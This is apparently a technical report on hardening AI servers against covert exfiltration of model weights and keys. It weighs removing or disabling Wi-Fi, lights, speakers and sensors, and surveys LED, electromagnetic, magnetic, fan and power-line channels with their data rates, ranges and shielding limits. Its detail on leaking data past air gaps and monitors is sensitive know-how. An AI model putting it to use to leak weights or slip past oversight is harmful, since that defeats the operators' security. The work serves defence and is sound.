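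Kühnapfel and colleagues checked the device trees of 1,394 boards in the Linux kernel and found that 679, about half, connect lights to suitable pins. Meta's Catalina may be a candidate, because a single BMC pin controls its locator light, but the device tree doesn't show whether there is a transistor between them, which would normally block the signal. The attack probably wouldn't work on the GB200's three system lights, because the shift registers that drive them only send values outward. On Vera Rubin, the chip that controls the lights also reads the power button, so it can handle inputs, but nobody seems to have tested whether it could sense a laser.

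This attack is hard to carry out in practice. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to one small light, and a mount steady enough to keep the beam on it when the building vibrates. The laser can pass through glass, but a Red Zone normally has no windows. Someone who has already brought a laser into the data hall could probably find an easier way to send the malware a command.

If a server has a microphone, it is a better target for a laser. Kühnapfel and colleagues cite work in which Sugawara's team gave commands to voice assistants by shining a laser at their microphones from 110 meters away. Temperature sensors let through very little data. According to the comparison in LED-it-GO, a channel that uses heat carries one to eight bits an hour.

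### Power lights that leak keys without malicious software

A power light can also act as a side channel, with no malware on the machine.

A processor draws slightly more or less power depending on the calculation it is doing, which makes the supply voltage dip and recover. In many cheap devices, the power light connects straight to the supply line with no smoothing, so its brightness follows the voltage. These variations are too small and fast for a person to see. *Optical Cryptanalysis* (Nassi, Vayner and colleagues, 2023) found that the power lights of two Raspberry Pi models and two USB hubs followed changes in the supply up to at least 500,000 times a second.

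When a device uses a secret key to sign or decrypt messages, the pattern of its power use can depend on the key. An observer who records its indicator light during many such operations can sometimes work out the key. Using a light sensor and equipment costing a few thousand dollars, Nassi and colleagues recovered keys for three encryption or signature methods from a smart card, a Samsung phone and Raspberry Pi computers, at distances of up to 25 meters.

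A second study, *Video-Based Cryptanalysis* by Nassi, Iluz and colleagues, recovered keys with ordinary cameras. It recovered a 256-bit signing key from a smart card by filming the light on the card reader with a hijacked security camera 16 meters away. It also recovered a 378-bit key from a phone by using an iPhone to film the light on a pair of USB speakers plugged into the hub where the phone was charging. Most cameras record each picture row by row. If the light fills the whole picture, each row is a separate measurement, so an iPhone 13 Pro Max can take about 60,000 measurements a second. The limit of 120 bits per second for phone cameras therefore doesn't apply to this kind of attack.

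Schneier (2023) lists several limitations of the attack in *Power LED Side-Channel Attack*. The camera has to record for 65 minutes while the card reader constantly repeats the same operation. The room lights have to be off at the longest distance, and can stay on only if the camera is about 2 meters away. The attack also needs cryptographic software that already leaks information through its timing or power use. Schneier does not expect the attack to recover keys in practice anytime soon.

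An AI server is probably a harder target than a card reader. Its BMC controls the front power light and works even when the server is off, which suggests that the light runs on a different supply from the main processors. A tray with two CPUs and four GPUs also does many things at once, so one signing operation would be hard to pick out. Both are reasons to expect a weaker signal, but only a measurement could show whether there is any signal.

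Removing only some of the lights may not be enough, because a server without its power light could still leak data through the light on a drive or a power supply. The speakers' light revealed the phone's key because the two devices shared a source of power, although the speakers played no part in the encryption. In the sensor study, the light on a USB hub gave a clearer signal of a Raspberry Pi's activity than the Pi's own light.

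Other lights can leak data directly. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Loughry and Umphress found that the lights on many modems flickered in step with the data passing through them. A light on one encryption device exposed the unencrypted text. The lights on a server's network ports may only show that traffic is passing, which reveals much less. A buyer would have to check the hardware to confirm this.

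### Weights, keys and everything in between

Sending 1 terabyte of model weights, or 8 trillion bits, over a Wi-Fi connection at 1 gigabit per second would take about 2.2 hours. Sending them through one indicator light at 4,000 bits per second would take about 63 years, though the same light could send a 256-bit key in 0.06 seconds.

| Channel | 256-bit key | 1 megabyte | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
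| Wi-Fi, 1 gigabit per second | Under a microsecond | 0.008 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Desk-phone light with sensitive sensor, 100,000 bits per second | 0.003 seconds | 80 seconds | 2.5 years |
| Drive light with sensor, 4,000 bits per second | 0.06 seconds | 33 minutes | 63 years |
| One light with phone camera, 30 bits per second | 9 seconds | 3 days | 8,500 years |
| Speaker at 9 meters, 10 bits per second | 26 seconds | 9 days | 25,000 years |
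| Network-card light without firmware control, 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 3 months | 250,000 years |

The middle column matters because a megabyte can hold a good deal of source code, or a detailed description of how a company trains its models. A competitor or a foreign government might want either almost as much as the weights. A single drive light could send a megabyte in half an hour if someone had left a light sensor nearby.

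The figure of 63 years also assumes one light, and many lights could send the data much faster. Ten thousand lights at 4,000 bits per second each would send the terabyte in about 2.3 days. At 100,000 bits per second each, they would match the Wi-Fi connection. At 30 bits per second each, as for a phone camera, they would take about 309 days. These are upper bounds from simple multiplication, and no experiment has come close to them.

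At about 600 lights per rack, 17 racks have ten thousand lights. The 4,000 figure comes from a drive's activity light, and a GB300 rack with eight drives in each tray has 144 of those. An attacker using only activity lights would need about 70 racks, and the example hall in the previous section had 500.

The main difficulty is the receiver, which has to see every light and tell each one from its neighbors. A single light sensor can't do this because, as Guri and colleagues note in the router study, it measures only the total amount of light that reaches it. They could still gain some speed by varying how many of one router's seven lights were on, but that method won't work for thousands of lights. The attacker would have to aim a separate sensor at each light or use a special camera that takes at least 8,000 frames a second. Either would be very hard to hide, so the estimate of 2.3 days does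 not describe a realistic threat.

The estimated 309-day transfer would need only ordinary cameras. The main problem is getting all the lights in view. A 4K picture has about 8 million pixels, or roughly 800 for each of 10,000 lights, but racks stand in rows along narrow aisles, so a camera sees the nearest ones well and the rest at a sharp angle. Seventeen racks would probably need several cameras, and some of the lights may be at the back. Many data centers already have security cameras in the aisles, which an attacker might take over instead of installing new ones. At the 15 bits per second that Guri's team measured for a security camera, the transfer would take about 620 days.

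Using more lights would shorten both times. At 30 bits per second each, all 300,000 lights in the example hall could in theory send the terabyte in about 10 days. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one would halve any of these times. But the malware would have to run on every server involved and keep thousands of lights blinking for days or months, in view of cameras that other people may also be watching. By the end of a 309-day transfer, the company would probably have replaced the model with a better one.

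The SL5 draft would ban cameras, the most convenient receiver for this attack, but someone who smuggled in a phone could still capture a key with just nine seconds of video.

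## What channels remain once the parts are gone?

The strongest objection to stripping servers is that ordinary components also send and receive signals, though they weren't designed to. A server without a Wi-Fi chip, speakers or lights still has memory, power cables, fans and circuit boards, and hostile software can use all of them as channels. The fastest of these channels carries more data than any indicator light in the experiments described above.

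Even without these parts, a server gives off radio waves, magnetic fields and sound. A wire gives off radio waves when its current changes, and the currents in a computer's memory change hundreds of millions of times a second. When a GPU's workload rises and falls, so do the current in its power cables and the magnetic field around them. Fans make sound by pushing air in pulses. A strip of copper that gives off radio waves can also pick them up. Designers can weaken these effects with shielding and careful layout, but a server still needs memory, power and cooling.

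### Radio emissions from memory

*BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020) showed that a program with ordinary user rights can make a computer's memory transmit data. An antenna close to the machine received 300,000 bits per second, with fewer than 1% of them wrong. An antenna in the next office, behind 15 centimeters of concrete, received 100,000 bits per second, with fewer than 0.5% wrong. At the higher speed, a megabyte takes 27 seconds to send and a terabyte of model weights takes 309 days.

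Using many servers at once might not speed this up much. Servers of the same model have memory that runs at almost the same frequency, so their signals would interfere unless they took turns transmitting. BitJabber is also unusually fast. According to *NoiseHopper* (2024), other electromagnetic covert channels run at 1,000 bits per second or less.

Zhan and colleagues tested two Dell desktop PCs with DDR3 memory, which is now two generations old. With metal cases, the signal was usable up to about 3 meters away, and with a glass side panel it reached more than 8 meters. AI servers also have metal cases, but the two PCs' cases blocked the signal by different amounts. A data-center GPU's main memory sits in the same package as the processor, and such short connections should make poorer antennas than a desktop's memory sockets, though only a measurement on an AI server could confirm that.

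Shen, Liu and colleagues designed for range rather than speed in *When LoRa Meets EMR* (2021). They borrowed a method from LoRa, a radio standard for battery-powered sensors. The method spreads each piece of data over a band of frequencies so that a receiver can detect it even when it is weaker than the background noise. They tested laptops, desktops and servers, and decoded signals from up to 250 meters away or through 78 decibels of shielding. In one demonstration the receiver was in a public area 120 meters from the building. The channel is slow, but it can send a password or a disk encryption key within a couple of minutes.

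This result matters for the SL5 draft, which requires 100 decibels of shielding. The receiver had no directional antenna or high-gain amplifier, and Shen and colleagues estimate that these would add 22 to 70 decibels. With the 78 they achieved, that makes at least 100. The total may be too high because an amplifier also amplifies noise, but a room that only just meets the specification seems to have little margin.

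Researchers are still finding new channels. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) uses emissions from video cables and works even when the monitor is off. *SPECTER* (2026) switches the power to USB ports on and off, which changes the state of connected devices and produces radio signals. Operators can reduce the risk from both by keeping the trays' monitor and USB sockets empty.

### Magnetic fields, fans and power cables

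Metal shielding works well against radio waves but poorly against slowly changing magnetic fields. Xiao, Feng and Han (2026), in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, used this weakness in a channel called MagWhisper. Their software varies a GPU's workload, and a magnetic sensor that costs about $3 detects the changing current in the GPU's power cables.

Researchers tested three consumer graphics cards and received about 133 bits per second, with error rates between 1.2% and 3.0%. At 72 bits per second, the signal escaped a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) with 0.9% of the bits wrong, and passed through 25 centimeters of concrete with 2.7% wrong. Adding error correction reduced the speed to 41 bits per second, at which a 256-byte private key takes about 50 seconds to send, and the researchers recovered such a key without errors.

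The signals in these tests ranged from roughly 430 to 1,300 hertz. The SL5 draft's shielding specification starts at 1,000 hertz, so a room could meet it and still let much of MagWhisper's signal through.

Distance is a better defence here. The team took most of its measurements 10 centimeters from the computer, and at 35 centimeters the error rate rose to 5.5%. Shen and colleagues put the range of an earlier magnetic channel at 1 to 1.5 meters. An AI rack draws far more current than a gaming PC, which could make its field stronger, but dozens of GPUs side by side would interfere with each other. MagWhisper needs nearly all of a GPU's time to reach its full speed, so on a busy AI server it would slow down other work and somebody might notice.

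The same software also changes the radio emissions of the GPU's memory. With a directional antenna, Xiao and colleagues received 133 bits per second from 14 meters away, with fewer than 0.7% of the bits wrong. Ordinary shielding blocks this version.

Sound also remains a channel after the speakers are removed. In *Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016), software on a desktop PC sped up and slowed down a cooling fan, and a phone recorded the change in pitch. The phone received 15 bits per minute at 1 meter and 10 per minute at 4 and 8 meters. At those rates, sending a 256-bit key would take 17 to 26 minutes, although each test message was only eight bits long.

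The speakers in MOSQUITO sent 10 bits per second at 9 meters, 60 times faster than the fan at 8 meters, so removing speakers is useful even though fans remain. Guri and colleagues ran their tests in a computer lab with seven workstations and air conditioning, and a data hall is much louder. They suggest water cooling, but current liquid-cooled trays still have fans.

A buzzer is a greater risk than a fan because it is a small speaker. *SPECTER* cites CASPER, 2023 work that sent inaudible sound through a motherboard's internal speaker. A buyer who orders servers without speakers should therefore specify that this includes the buzzer.

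Software can also send data through the power cable by making the processor draw more or less power. Zhan and colleagues cite an experiment by Guri's team that reached 1,000 bits per second this way. The receiver has to be attached to the building's wiring, so the attacker needs access to an electrical panel or the cables leading to it.

### Receiving commands without a radio

Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) showed in *Talking to the Airgap* that malware can turn a device without a radio into a radio receiver. The copper traces on the circuit board act as an antenna. The circuits at the chip's pins distort the incoming signal, which turns a fast oscillation into a small, steady shift in voltage. Many chips have an analog-to-digital converter, which measures voltage, and software can read the shift from it. The attacker sends a one by switching a transmitter on and a zero by switching it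 off.

Researchers tested 14 devices: eight hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, a hobby drone, three development boards and two circuit boards of their own design. All of them picked up signals between 300 and 1,000 megahertz, but some picked them up much better than others. On one wallet, only 2 of the 44 connections that the converter could measure responded to radio, compared with all 87 on one of the researchers' own boards.

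Detecting a signal is easier than receiving data, and the team tested data reception on only one type of development board. At 1,000 bits per second, the board received about 12,000 bits without error from 3 meters away. At 20 meters, 781 of 12,565 bits (6.2%) were wrong, but an attacker could fix these errors with standard error correction. Reception also worked with the board 5 meters away behind a concrete wall.

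The transmitter for these tests had a power of about 20 watts, far more than a Wi-Fi router. Staat and colleagues estimate that a 0.2-watt transmitter, which fits on a single chip, would reach 2 meters. They tried 0.05 watts at 1 meter and got 7.9% of the bits wrong.

The paper's highest figure, 100,000 bits per second, comes from a different test. The transmitter sent alternating ones and zeros, and the pattern was still recognizable at that speed. Staat and colleagues didn't report an error rate for this test, and the transmitter was probably only 1 meter away, their usual distance in the laboratory. The abstract mentions "tens of meters" and that speed in one sentence, but they didn't show both in the same test.

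An attacker who can't get near the target in advance could practise on another machine of the same model. The team compared six boards of the same model and found 55 combinations of connection and settings that worked on all of them. The attacker in the SL5 draft has a budget of up to $1 billion, so they could afford to buy an AI server for practice.

Staat and colleagues tried two countermeasures, metal shielding and a better board layout. Boards no longer showed a measurable response inside a plastic case wrapped in aluminum foil or a purpose-built shielding box. To test the layout, they made two versions of the same board, one with a continuous layer of copper underneath, called a ground plane. This cut the number of sensitive connections from 87 to 53. On two connections they examined closely, it reduced sensitivity by more than 20 decibels (a factor of 100 in power). They also suggest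 monitoring the radio spectrum or jamming it, but didn't test either.

Standard emission tests measure only what leaves a device, so a pass doesn't guarantee protection against incoming signals. A buyer who relies on a supplier's emission certificate would need a separate test for reception.

### Could a server's BMC do the same?

The AST2600 chip has the main component this attack needs, an analog-to-digital converter that firmware can read. On Meta's Catalina tray, seven of the chip's 16 analog inputs are unused, so malware could read them without disturbing the server's normal voltage checks.

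But the study tested only small, bare boards with one family of chips, STM32 microcontrollers. A server board usually has several ground planes and sits in a metal case. The BMC's converter distinguishes 1,024 voltage levels, compared with 4,096 for the development board's, so the BMC might miss a weak signal. Components that smooth the voltage at an input could also filter out the data.

On the other hand, a server has long cables, and cables can be antennas. When Staat and colleagues unplugged the USB cable from their development board, one connection stopped responding and another became more sensitive, so the effect of a cable is hard to predict.

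Nobody seems to have tried this attack on a BMC, and the evidence doesn't support a confident guess about whether it would work. A server manufacturer could find out with one spare tray, a radio transmitter and custom firmware. The manufacturer should test the tray with its covers on, as it normally runs, and with them off, because technicians sometimes work on open machines.

### Temperature sensors and headphones

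In the BitWhisper experiment, Guri's team used one computer to warm another 40 centimeters away, whose temperature sensor could receive eight bits an hour, or about 0.002 bits per second. At that rate, a one-byte command takes an hour and a 256-bit key takes 32 hours. The channel could carry a command such as "stop" if the two machines are close together and the cooling system doesn't remove the heat first.

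Radio can also send data through a temperature sensor. Staat and colleagues cite an experiment by Kasmi and others in which a kilowatt-range transmitter sent 2.5 bits per second over 20 meters by disturbing the sensor's readings. That is more than 1,000 times faster than heat, but such a powerful transmitter would be hard to hide from anyone who monitors the spectrum.

Headphones are a better receiver. *SPEAKE(a)R* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) uses them as microphones, which works because both devices operate on the same principle and the audio chips in many PCs let software turn a headphone socket into a microphone input. The team recorded intelligible speech from several meters away. From the measured signal and noise, they calculated that the headphones could in theory receive close to 1,000 bits per second, but they didn't send data at that speed.

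Removing parts completely closes the channel that uses a speaker as a microphone, because it needs both an audio chip and a speaker plugged into it. The NVL72 trays don't appear to have the chip. Most modern loudspeakers can't be used this way either, because their built-in amplifiers pass signals in only one direction. But Guri and colleagues quote US government guidance from 1995 which warns that the speakers of paging and public address systems can act as microphones, and a data hall may have such a system.

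### What shielding, noise and distance can do

| Channel | Direction | Bits per second | Distance | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory emissions, BitJabber | Out | 300,000 | Point-blank | Metal shielding |
| Memory emissions, BitJabber | Out | 100,000 | Next room | Metal shielding |
| Memory emissions, LoRa method | Out | Low; a key in minutes | Up to 250 m | More than 78 decibels of shielding |
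| GPU magnetic field | Out | 133 | Tens of centimeters | Distance |
| Power cable | Out | 1,000 | Along the wiring | Power filters |
| Fan noise | Out | 0.17–0.25 | 1–8 m | Noise, distance |
| Board without a radio | In | 1,000 | 20 m | Metal shielding |
| Temperature sensor, by radio | In | 2.5 | 20 m | Metal shielding |
| Temperature sensor, by heat | In | 0.002 | 0.4 m | Distance, airflow |
| Headphones | In | About 1,000, calculated | Several meters | No audio chip |

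The usual reply to the objection is that removing parts eliminates the fastest and longest-range channels, and that other defences can handle the rest. This is right for radios. A 1 gigabit per second Wi-Fi connection is more than 3,000 times faster than BitJabber, and any nearby phone or laptop can receive it.

Removing the radio also makes shielding far more effective, because a Wi-Fi chip can typically detect a signal of about a billionth of a milliwatt, while the development board needed about 0.2 milliwatts. If the server is behind a shield that meets the 100-decibel specification, an attacker 20 meters away could reach a Wi-Fi chip with a transmitter of roughly 1 to 10 kilowatts. Reaching the board would require about 200 gigawatts, which is impossible in practice, instead of the 20 watts needed without a shield.

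The case for removing lights is weaker. BitJabber is three times faster than the fastest light that Kühnapfel and colleagues measured, and 75 times faster than a drive light. If an attacker can put a radio receiver near an unshielded server, removing its lights does little to limit how much data can get out. Removing the lights matters more once the operator has dealt with the radio emissions, or when the likely receiver is a phone camera.

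Real attackers have mostly used simpler methods. Guri cites a list from the security company ESET of more than 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped networks, including Stuxnet and Agent.btz, as examples of malware that travels on USB drives. An operator with poorly controlled USB ports should probably fix those before addressing leaks through a GPU's magnetic field. Still, the public record might not include a successful attack by one of the most capable states.

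### How much would the other defences cost?

The most detailed estimate is in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper considers a future international agreement on AI under which inspectors would monitor data centers belonging to a country they don't trust. The monitors sit on the network cables, so the inspectors need to know that little data can get out any other way.

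MIRI accepts channels of a few thousand bits per second rather than trying to block every signal. It considers channels that slow useless for most secret training and nearly useless for secretly running a model. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each would take more than three years.

The method relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest possible data rate of a noisy channel:

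C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. The defender can lower the rate by weakening the signal or adding noise. For example, to limit a 1-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times (62 decibels) weaker than the noise. This limit also applies to the LoRa method, which is why it can work with a signal weaker than the noise, but only slowly.

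In MIRI's example design, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds eight NVL72 racks, with more metal between them. Jammers inside fill the radio spectrum with noise, while antennas monitor for unexpected signals. Unlike an attacker, the defenders know exactly what noise the jammers produce and can subtract it from what the antennas pick up. Gaps and vibration-absorbing mounts stop sound from traveling through the floor, and the cooling water falls through open air inside a tank so that neither sound nor electrical signals can travel out through it.

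Zhan and colleagues warn that ordinary random noise is less effective against BitJabber because its receiver spreads the noise out when it processes the signal. They recommend noise that imitates how the memory's clock frequency varies.

Power cables are the hardest channel to limit. Commercial filters block high frequencies but must pass the low ones that carry power, and MIRI calculates that these could still carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second of data on each cable. With 64 cables per group of racks, the total is between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second, far above the target. MIRI proposes also adding noise and monitoring to each cable, and expects this to cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

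The parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. MIRI labels the estimate a work in progress, and the whole analysis came from a three-week research project. The estimate assumes mass production for worldwide use, and the price of power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers currently make many of them by hand to order. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time. Nobody has built the design, and MIRI expects that countries would want to test a prototype first.

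MIRI also assumes what it calls a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it is unlikely to get caught. Under an agreement, a country that is caught once has lost, so even an imperfect sensor can deter it. But a spy agency that steals an AI company's model might not care if the company finds out a week later, as long as it has the data.

In another respect, MIRI's problem is harder because its attacker owns the building and can hide purpose-built transmitters inside the servers. MIRI cites an experiment in which special devices attached to steel used ultrasound to send 17 million bits per second through 6 centimeters of the metal. An AI company protecting its own data center can control who installs the hardware, but it still has to worry about implants from the supply chain.

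The bigger difficulty for an AI company is the leakage MIRI accepts. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 51 years, but a megabyte of source code would take 27 minutes and a 256-bit key about a twentieth of a second. MIRI's design could therefore protect the weights from being copied directly, at a low cost if the estimate holds. To protect keys and other small secrets, the company would have to reduce the leakage much further or prevent malware from reading them.

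## How are the parts removed or disabled, and what does maintenance lose?

Malicious software can turn a part back on if it was only disabled in settings, but not if the circuit was physically broken, for example by removing a chip. Methods that break the circuit differ mainly in cost and in how easily a person could reverse them.

| Method | What could undo it |
|---|---|
| Operating-system setting | Malware with administrator rights |
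| BIOS or BMC setting | Malware that controls the firmware or the BMC |
| Permanent fuse or board jumper | Fuse: nothing, if the circuit itself enforces it. Jumper: a person with the case open |
| Cut power line | A person with a soldering iron |
| Pulled module | A person with a spare module |
| Desoldered part | A person with the part and soldering equipment |
| Part never fitted | The same, though some boards will also lack the supporting parts |

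The SL5 draft requires wireless capabilities "physically removed or disabled". On the strict reading, only the methods from the fuse downward would comply.

### Settings that software can reverse

An administrator can stop Linux from loading the driver for a Wi-Fi chip, but malware with the same rights can load it again. Network-port lights are even harder to control this way because malware can make them blink in several ways. Guri lists three: using the card's driver or firmware, changing the connection speed (which changes the light's color), and running ordinary commands that identify a port or turn it off and on.

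Guri suggests rewriting the settings stored on the network card so that its lights keep a fixed color and blinking rate. This would stop a program that can use only the ordinary commands. But he also describes malware that controls the lights by writing to the same kind of memory, so the fix would not stop an attacker who can change the card's firmware.

Turning off a light through the BMC has the same weakness. According to OpenBMC's instructions for adding lights, a developer names each light in the device tree and gives the pin it connects to. Linux then creates a file called "brightness" for that light, which the root account can write to. An administrator turns the light off by writing a zero to the file, but an intruder with root access can send data through the light by writing a sequence of ones and zeros.

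Deleting the light from the device tree removes the file but leaves the wire from the chip to the light. An intruder who can install firmware can put the entry back. A light that is off may still receive signals, as the laser experiments with router and phone lights showed. Loughry (2019) likewise concluded in “Oops! Had the silly thing in reverse” that an attacker can send signals into a computer through its front-panel lights under realistic conditions.

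NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers attacked widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, including one that ran their code during a login attempt, without a valid password. From the BMC, they could write to the memory chip that holds the main computer's firmware settings, and they used this to turn off Secure Boot, which blocks unauthorized operating systems. An intruder could probably turn a disabled Wi-Fi chip back on the same way, if the BIOS keeps that setting in the same memory.

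AMI has since fixed those flaws, and Meta's Catalina uses different firmware, but other teams keep finding new ones:

- In June 2025, the US government added a BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, for the first time, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The flaw let attackers bypass the login remotely.
- TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) reports that the security company Binarly found a way around an earlier fix and could install malicious BMC firmware that passed Supermicro's checks.
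- Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes another flaw, which could let an attacker with administrator rights compromise the BMC permanently.
- In August 2026, InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) reported that researchers were still warning about thousands of exposed servers.

Outsiders can't reach the management network of an air-gapped site, but malware that is already inside may be able to.

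### Changes to the hardware

A permanent fuse is a bit inside a chip that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset. It suits circuits inside a larger chip, such as the audio circuit in a GPU. Software can't restore a circuit that the fuse directly disconnects, but if the chip relies on firmware to read the fuse and disable the circuit, altered firmware can ignore the fuse. The same distinction applies to jumpers, which are small removable connectors between two points on a board, so a buyer should ask whether the jumper carries the part's power or only a signal to the firmware.

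Cutting the power line is more reliable and often requires removing only one tiny component. The manufacturer should still test the result, because some chips can draw a little power through their data connections.

Pulling a module is the easiest change to make and to reverse. Desoldering takes longer, and the heat can damage nearby parts. Leaving the part off at the factory avoids both problems, if the manufacturer will offer such a version.

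| Part | Preferred method | Second choice | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi card in a socket | Order without it, or pull it | Cut the socket's power | Removing the driver |
| Wi-Fi chip on the board | Order a board without it | Desolder it or cut its power | BIOS setting |
| Buzzer | Leave it off | Desolder it | Muting it in firmware |
| Audio codec (converts between digital and analog sound) | Leave it off | Cut its power | BIOS setting |
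| Network-port lights | Leave off the resistors that feed them | Opaque cover | Settings stored on the card |
| BMC-driven lights | Leave off the lights | Opaque cover | BMC setting |

Many network jacks have built-in lights, each of which normally needs a resistor to limit its current. The manufacturer can keep the same jack and leave out the resistor, which costs a fraction of a cent. The circuit is then open and the light stays dark. This also blocks signals sent by shining a laser at the light, provided that the resistor would sit between the light and the chip.

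### A small-scale precedent

News organizations already remove radios from some of their computers. Journalists who receive documents from anonymous sources through SecureDrop decrypt the documents on an offline computer called the Secure Viewing Station. SecureDrop's hardware guide instructs them to remove all wireless hardware from this computer before using it, and also recommends removing the hard drive and wired network hardware.

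The guide has a weaker rule for SecureDrop's servers, which are online. The Wi-Fi hardware can't be removed from some of the small PCs it recommends as servers, so the installer disconnects the antenna wires and covers the loose ends with tape. On one older model, the installer also turns off the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, audio, microphone and infrared receiver in the BIOS. A radio without an antenna can still transmit weakly, and malware could reverse the BIOS settings. For the offline computer, the guide calls models with "integrated wireless" unsuitable.

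That distinction seems right for an AI company too, with the stricter rule for the machines that hold the weights. But removing parts by hand won't scale. On one model, the Wi-Fi card is under the slot for the solid-state drive, and removing it requires a 5-millimeter nut driver. If that takes ten minutes per server, 50,000 servers would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work, and every machine would have to be opened after it left the factory.

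### Covers, doors and filters for lights

Removing a light is the most secure option, but the light studies all mention simpler ones. Zhou and colleagues rate both covering the lights and cutting their leads as cheap and effective but inconvenient for users. They rate shielding the windows and banning cameras as effective but expensive, and a ban needs constant supervision. In the router study, Guri and colleagues warn that covered lights make it harder to test equipment and check that it works.

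The big advantage of a cover over cutting the leads is that a technician can lift it. It also blocks light in both directions. But tape can peel off in warm air, and a careless technician may not put it back. The studies involved only a few lights, while 50,000 compute trays with 24 lights each have 1.2 million. At 20 seconds per light, covering them would take about 6,700 hours. A molded panel that fits over the front of the tray would make more sense, as long as it lets air through.

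Fitting closed rack doors takes even less work, because 50,000 trays at 18 per rack fill about 2,800 racks. Ordinary rack doors are often mesh to let air reach the fans, and a camera can see bright lights through mesh. The SL5 draft already requires shielded racks for some Weight Enclave systems. A shielded rack has to be closed on all sides, with vents that block radio waves, so it should hide most of the light too.

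A closed door is good protection against security cameras and passers-by, but technicians have to open it for repairs, so it does little to stop a dishonest one. In half an hour, a phone camera receiving 30 bits per second from one indicator light could collect 54,000 bits, enough for about 200 encryption keys.

Electrical filters keep the light usable but make it change more slowly. In the keyboard study, Guri and colleagues propose, for example, that the keyboard's driver lock a light's state for one second after each change. They acknowledge that malware could bypass this lock. A circuit between the chip and the light would be much harder to bypass.

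A sender can get more than one bit per second through a light with a one-second lock by varying how long it waits after the lock ends. If it chooses among 16 waiting times spread over half a second, each change carries four bits and takes about 1.25 seconds, for roughly 3 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 80 seconds and a megabyte about a month, compared with 33 minutes for a megabyte through an unfiltered drive light. If a camera could see all 600 lights in a rack, the megabyte would take only about 70 minutes. Filters therefore protect larger files quite well when few lights are visible, but they hardly protect keys at all.

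Filters are compatible with existing practice. *OCP LED Policy Support* (Hansen, 2024) summarizes the Open Compute Project's rules for indicator lights, which permit only three states: off, on, and blinking with half a second on and half a second off. Technicians don't need lights that change 4,000 times a second. The rules alone don't limit an attacker, because software produces the blinking, but a manufacturer could build a circuit that permits nothing faster. The same circuit could smooth out the tiny variations in brightness through which some power lights leak keys.

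Another proposal is to make the lights blink randomly to hide any signal. Guri and colleagues note that malware can bypass the random blinking if it is implemented in software, and that building it into the device requires the manufacturer's help. A manufacturer willing to redesign the board could omit the lights instead.

### Which sensors have to stay?

Most of them, because the BMC relies on them to control cooling and detect faults.

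Operators also use the readings to find failing machines. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a South Korean project's cluster of 63 servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each. Researchers examined 751 measurements for early signs of ten GPU failures and found that no single measurement warned consistently across failure types. They concluded that detection has to combine several signals. Removing one sensor may therefore do little harm, but it is hard to predict which sensors will help detect a future fault.

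The alternative is to keep the sensors and limit how much data can get in through them. The maximum rate is

R = f × log₂(L)

where f is the number of readings per second and L is the number of levels that a sender can reliably produce. A BMC input with 1,024 levels can take in up to 10 bits per reading. At 1,000 readings a second, the limit is 10,000 bits per second, although noise would make the real rate much lower. With one reading a minute and 16 usable levels, the limit is 4 bits a minute. A one-byte command would take two minutes and a 256-bit key just over an hour.

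Slower readings would therefore defeat an attacker who wants to send in a large program, but not one who only wants to send "stop". They would not affect the BitWhisper heat channel, because it takes more than seven minutes to send each bit.

Lower precision works better against heat, as long as a tiny temperature change can't change the reading. If a sensor simply rounds to the nearest 5 degrees, and the true temperature is just below the point where it rounds up, a rise of a fraction of a degree changes the reading and the attacker loses almost nothing. The sensor should instead keep its old reading until the temperature has moved by a full 5 degrees. An attacker would then have to heat the machine much more, which takes longer and is easier to notice.

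These limits have to be enforced outside the BMC's firmware, because malware in the BMC could otherwise read the original values before they are rounded. They can be built into the sensor itself, a filter on its connection, or a small separate chip whose program nobody can change. Emergency protection shouldn't depend on the occasional, approximate readings that software gets. A simple circuit can cut the power when the current or temperature passes a fixed threshold.

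Fan control can probably tolerate this, because temperatures in a server room change over seconds or minutes. Fault prediction would suffer more, particularly if the limits applied to the GPUs' own sensors, which only NVIDIA could change. A reasonable compromise is to limit the sensors that someone outside the tray can influence most easily, such as the one that measures incoming air. The manufacturer could also connect the BMC's unused analog inputs to ground. On Catalina, this would remove seven possible radio receivers without losing any useful readings.

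### How technicians use the lights

An administrator marks the machine that needs attention by turning on its locator light remotely. NVIDIA describes this light in a switch manual as a way to find one system within a cluster.

Fault lights show technicians which part is broken. In an example from OpenBMC's design notes, when a memory module on a plug-in card is faulty, the BMC can turn on one light on the server's case, another on the card and a third next to the module. In its GB200 service manual, NVIDIA tells technicians to find a failed power supply by its amber light.

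Some lights prevent mistakes. Lenovo says the activity light on a GB300 tray's drive is green when a technician may remove the drive and white when they may not. The light on a high-speed network port blinks yellow when the connection has an error, so a technician who replaces a cable can see immediately whether the new one works.

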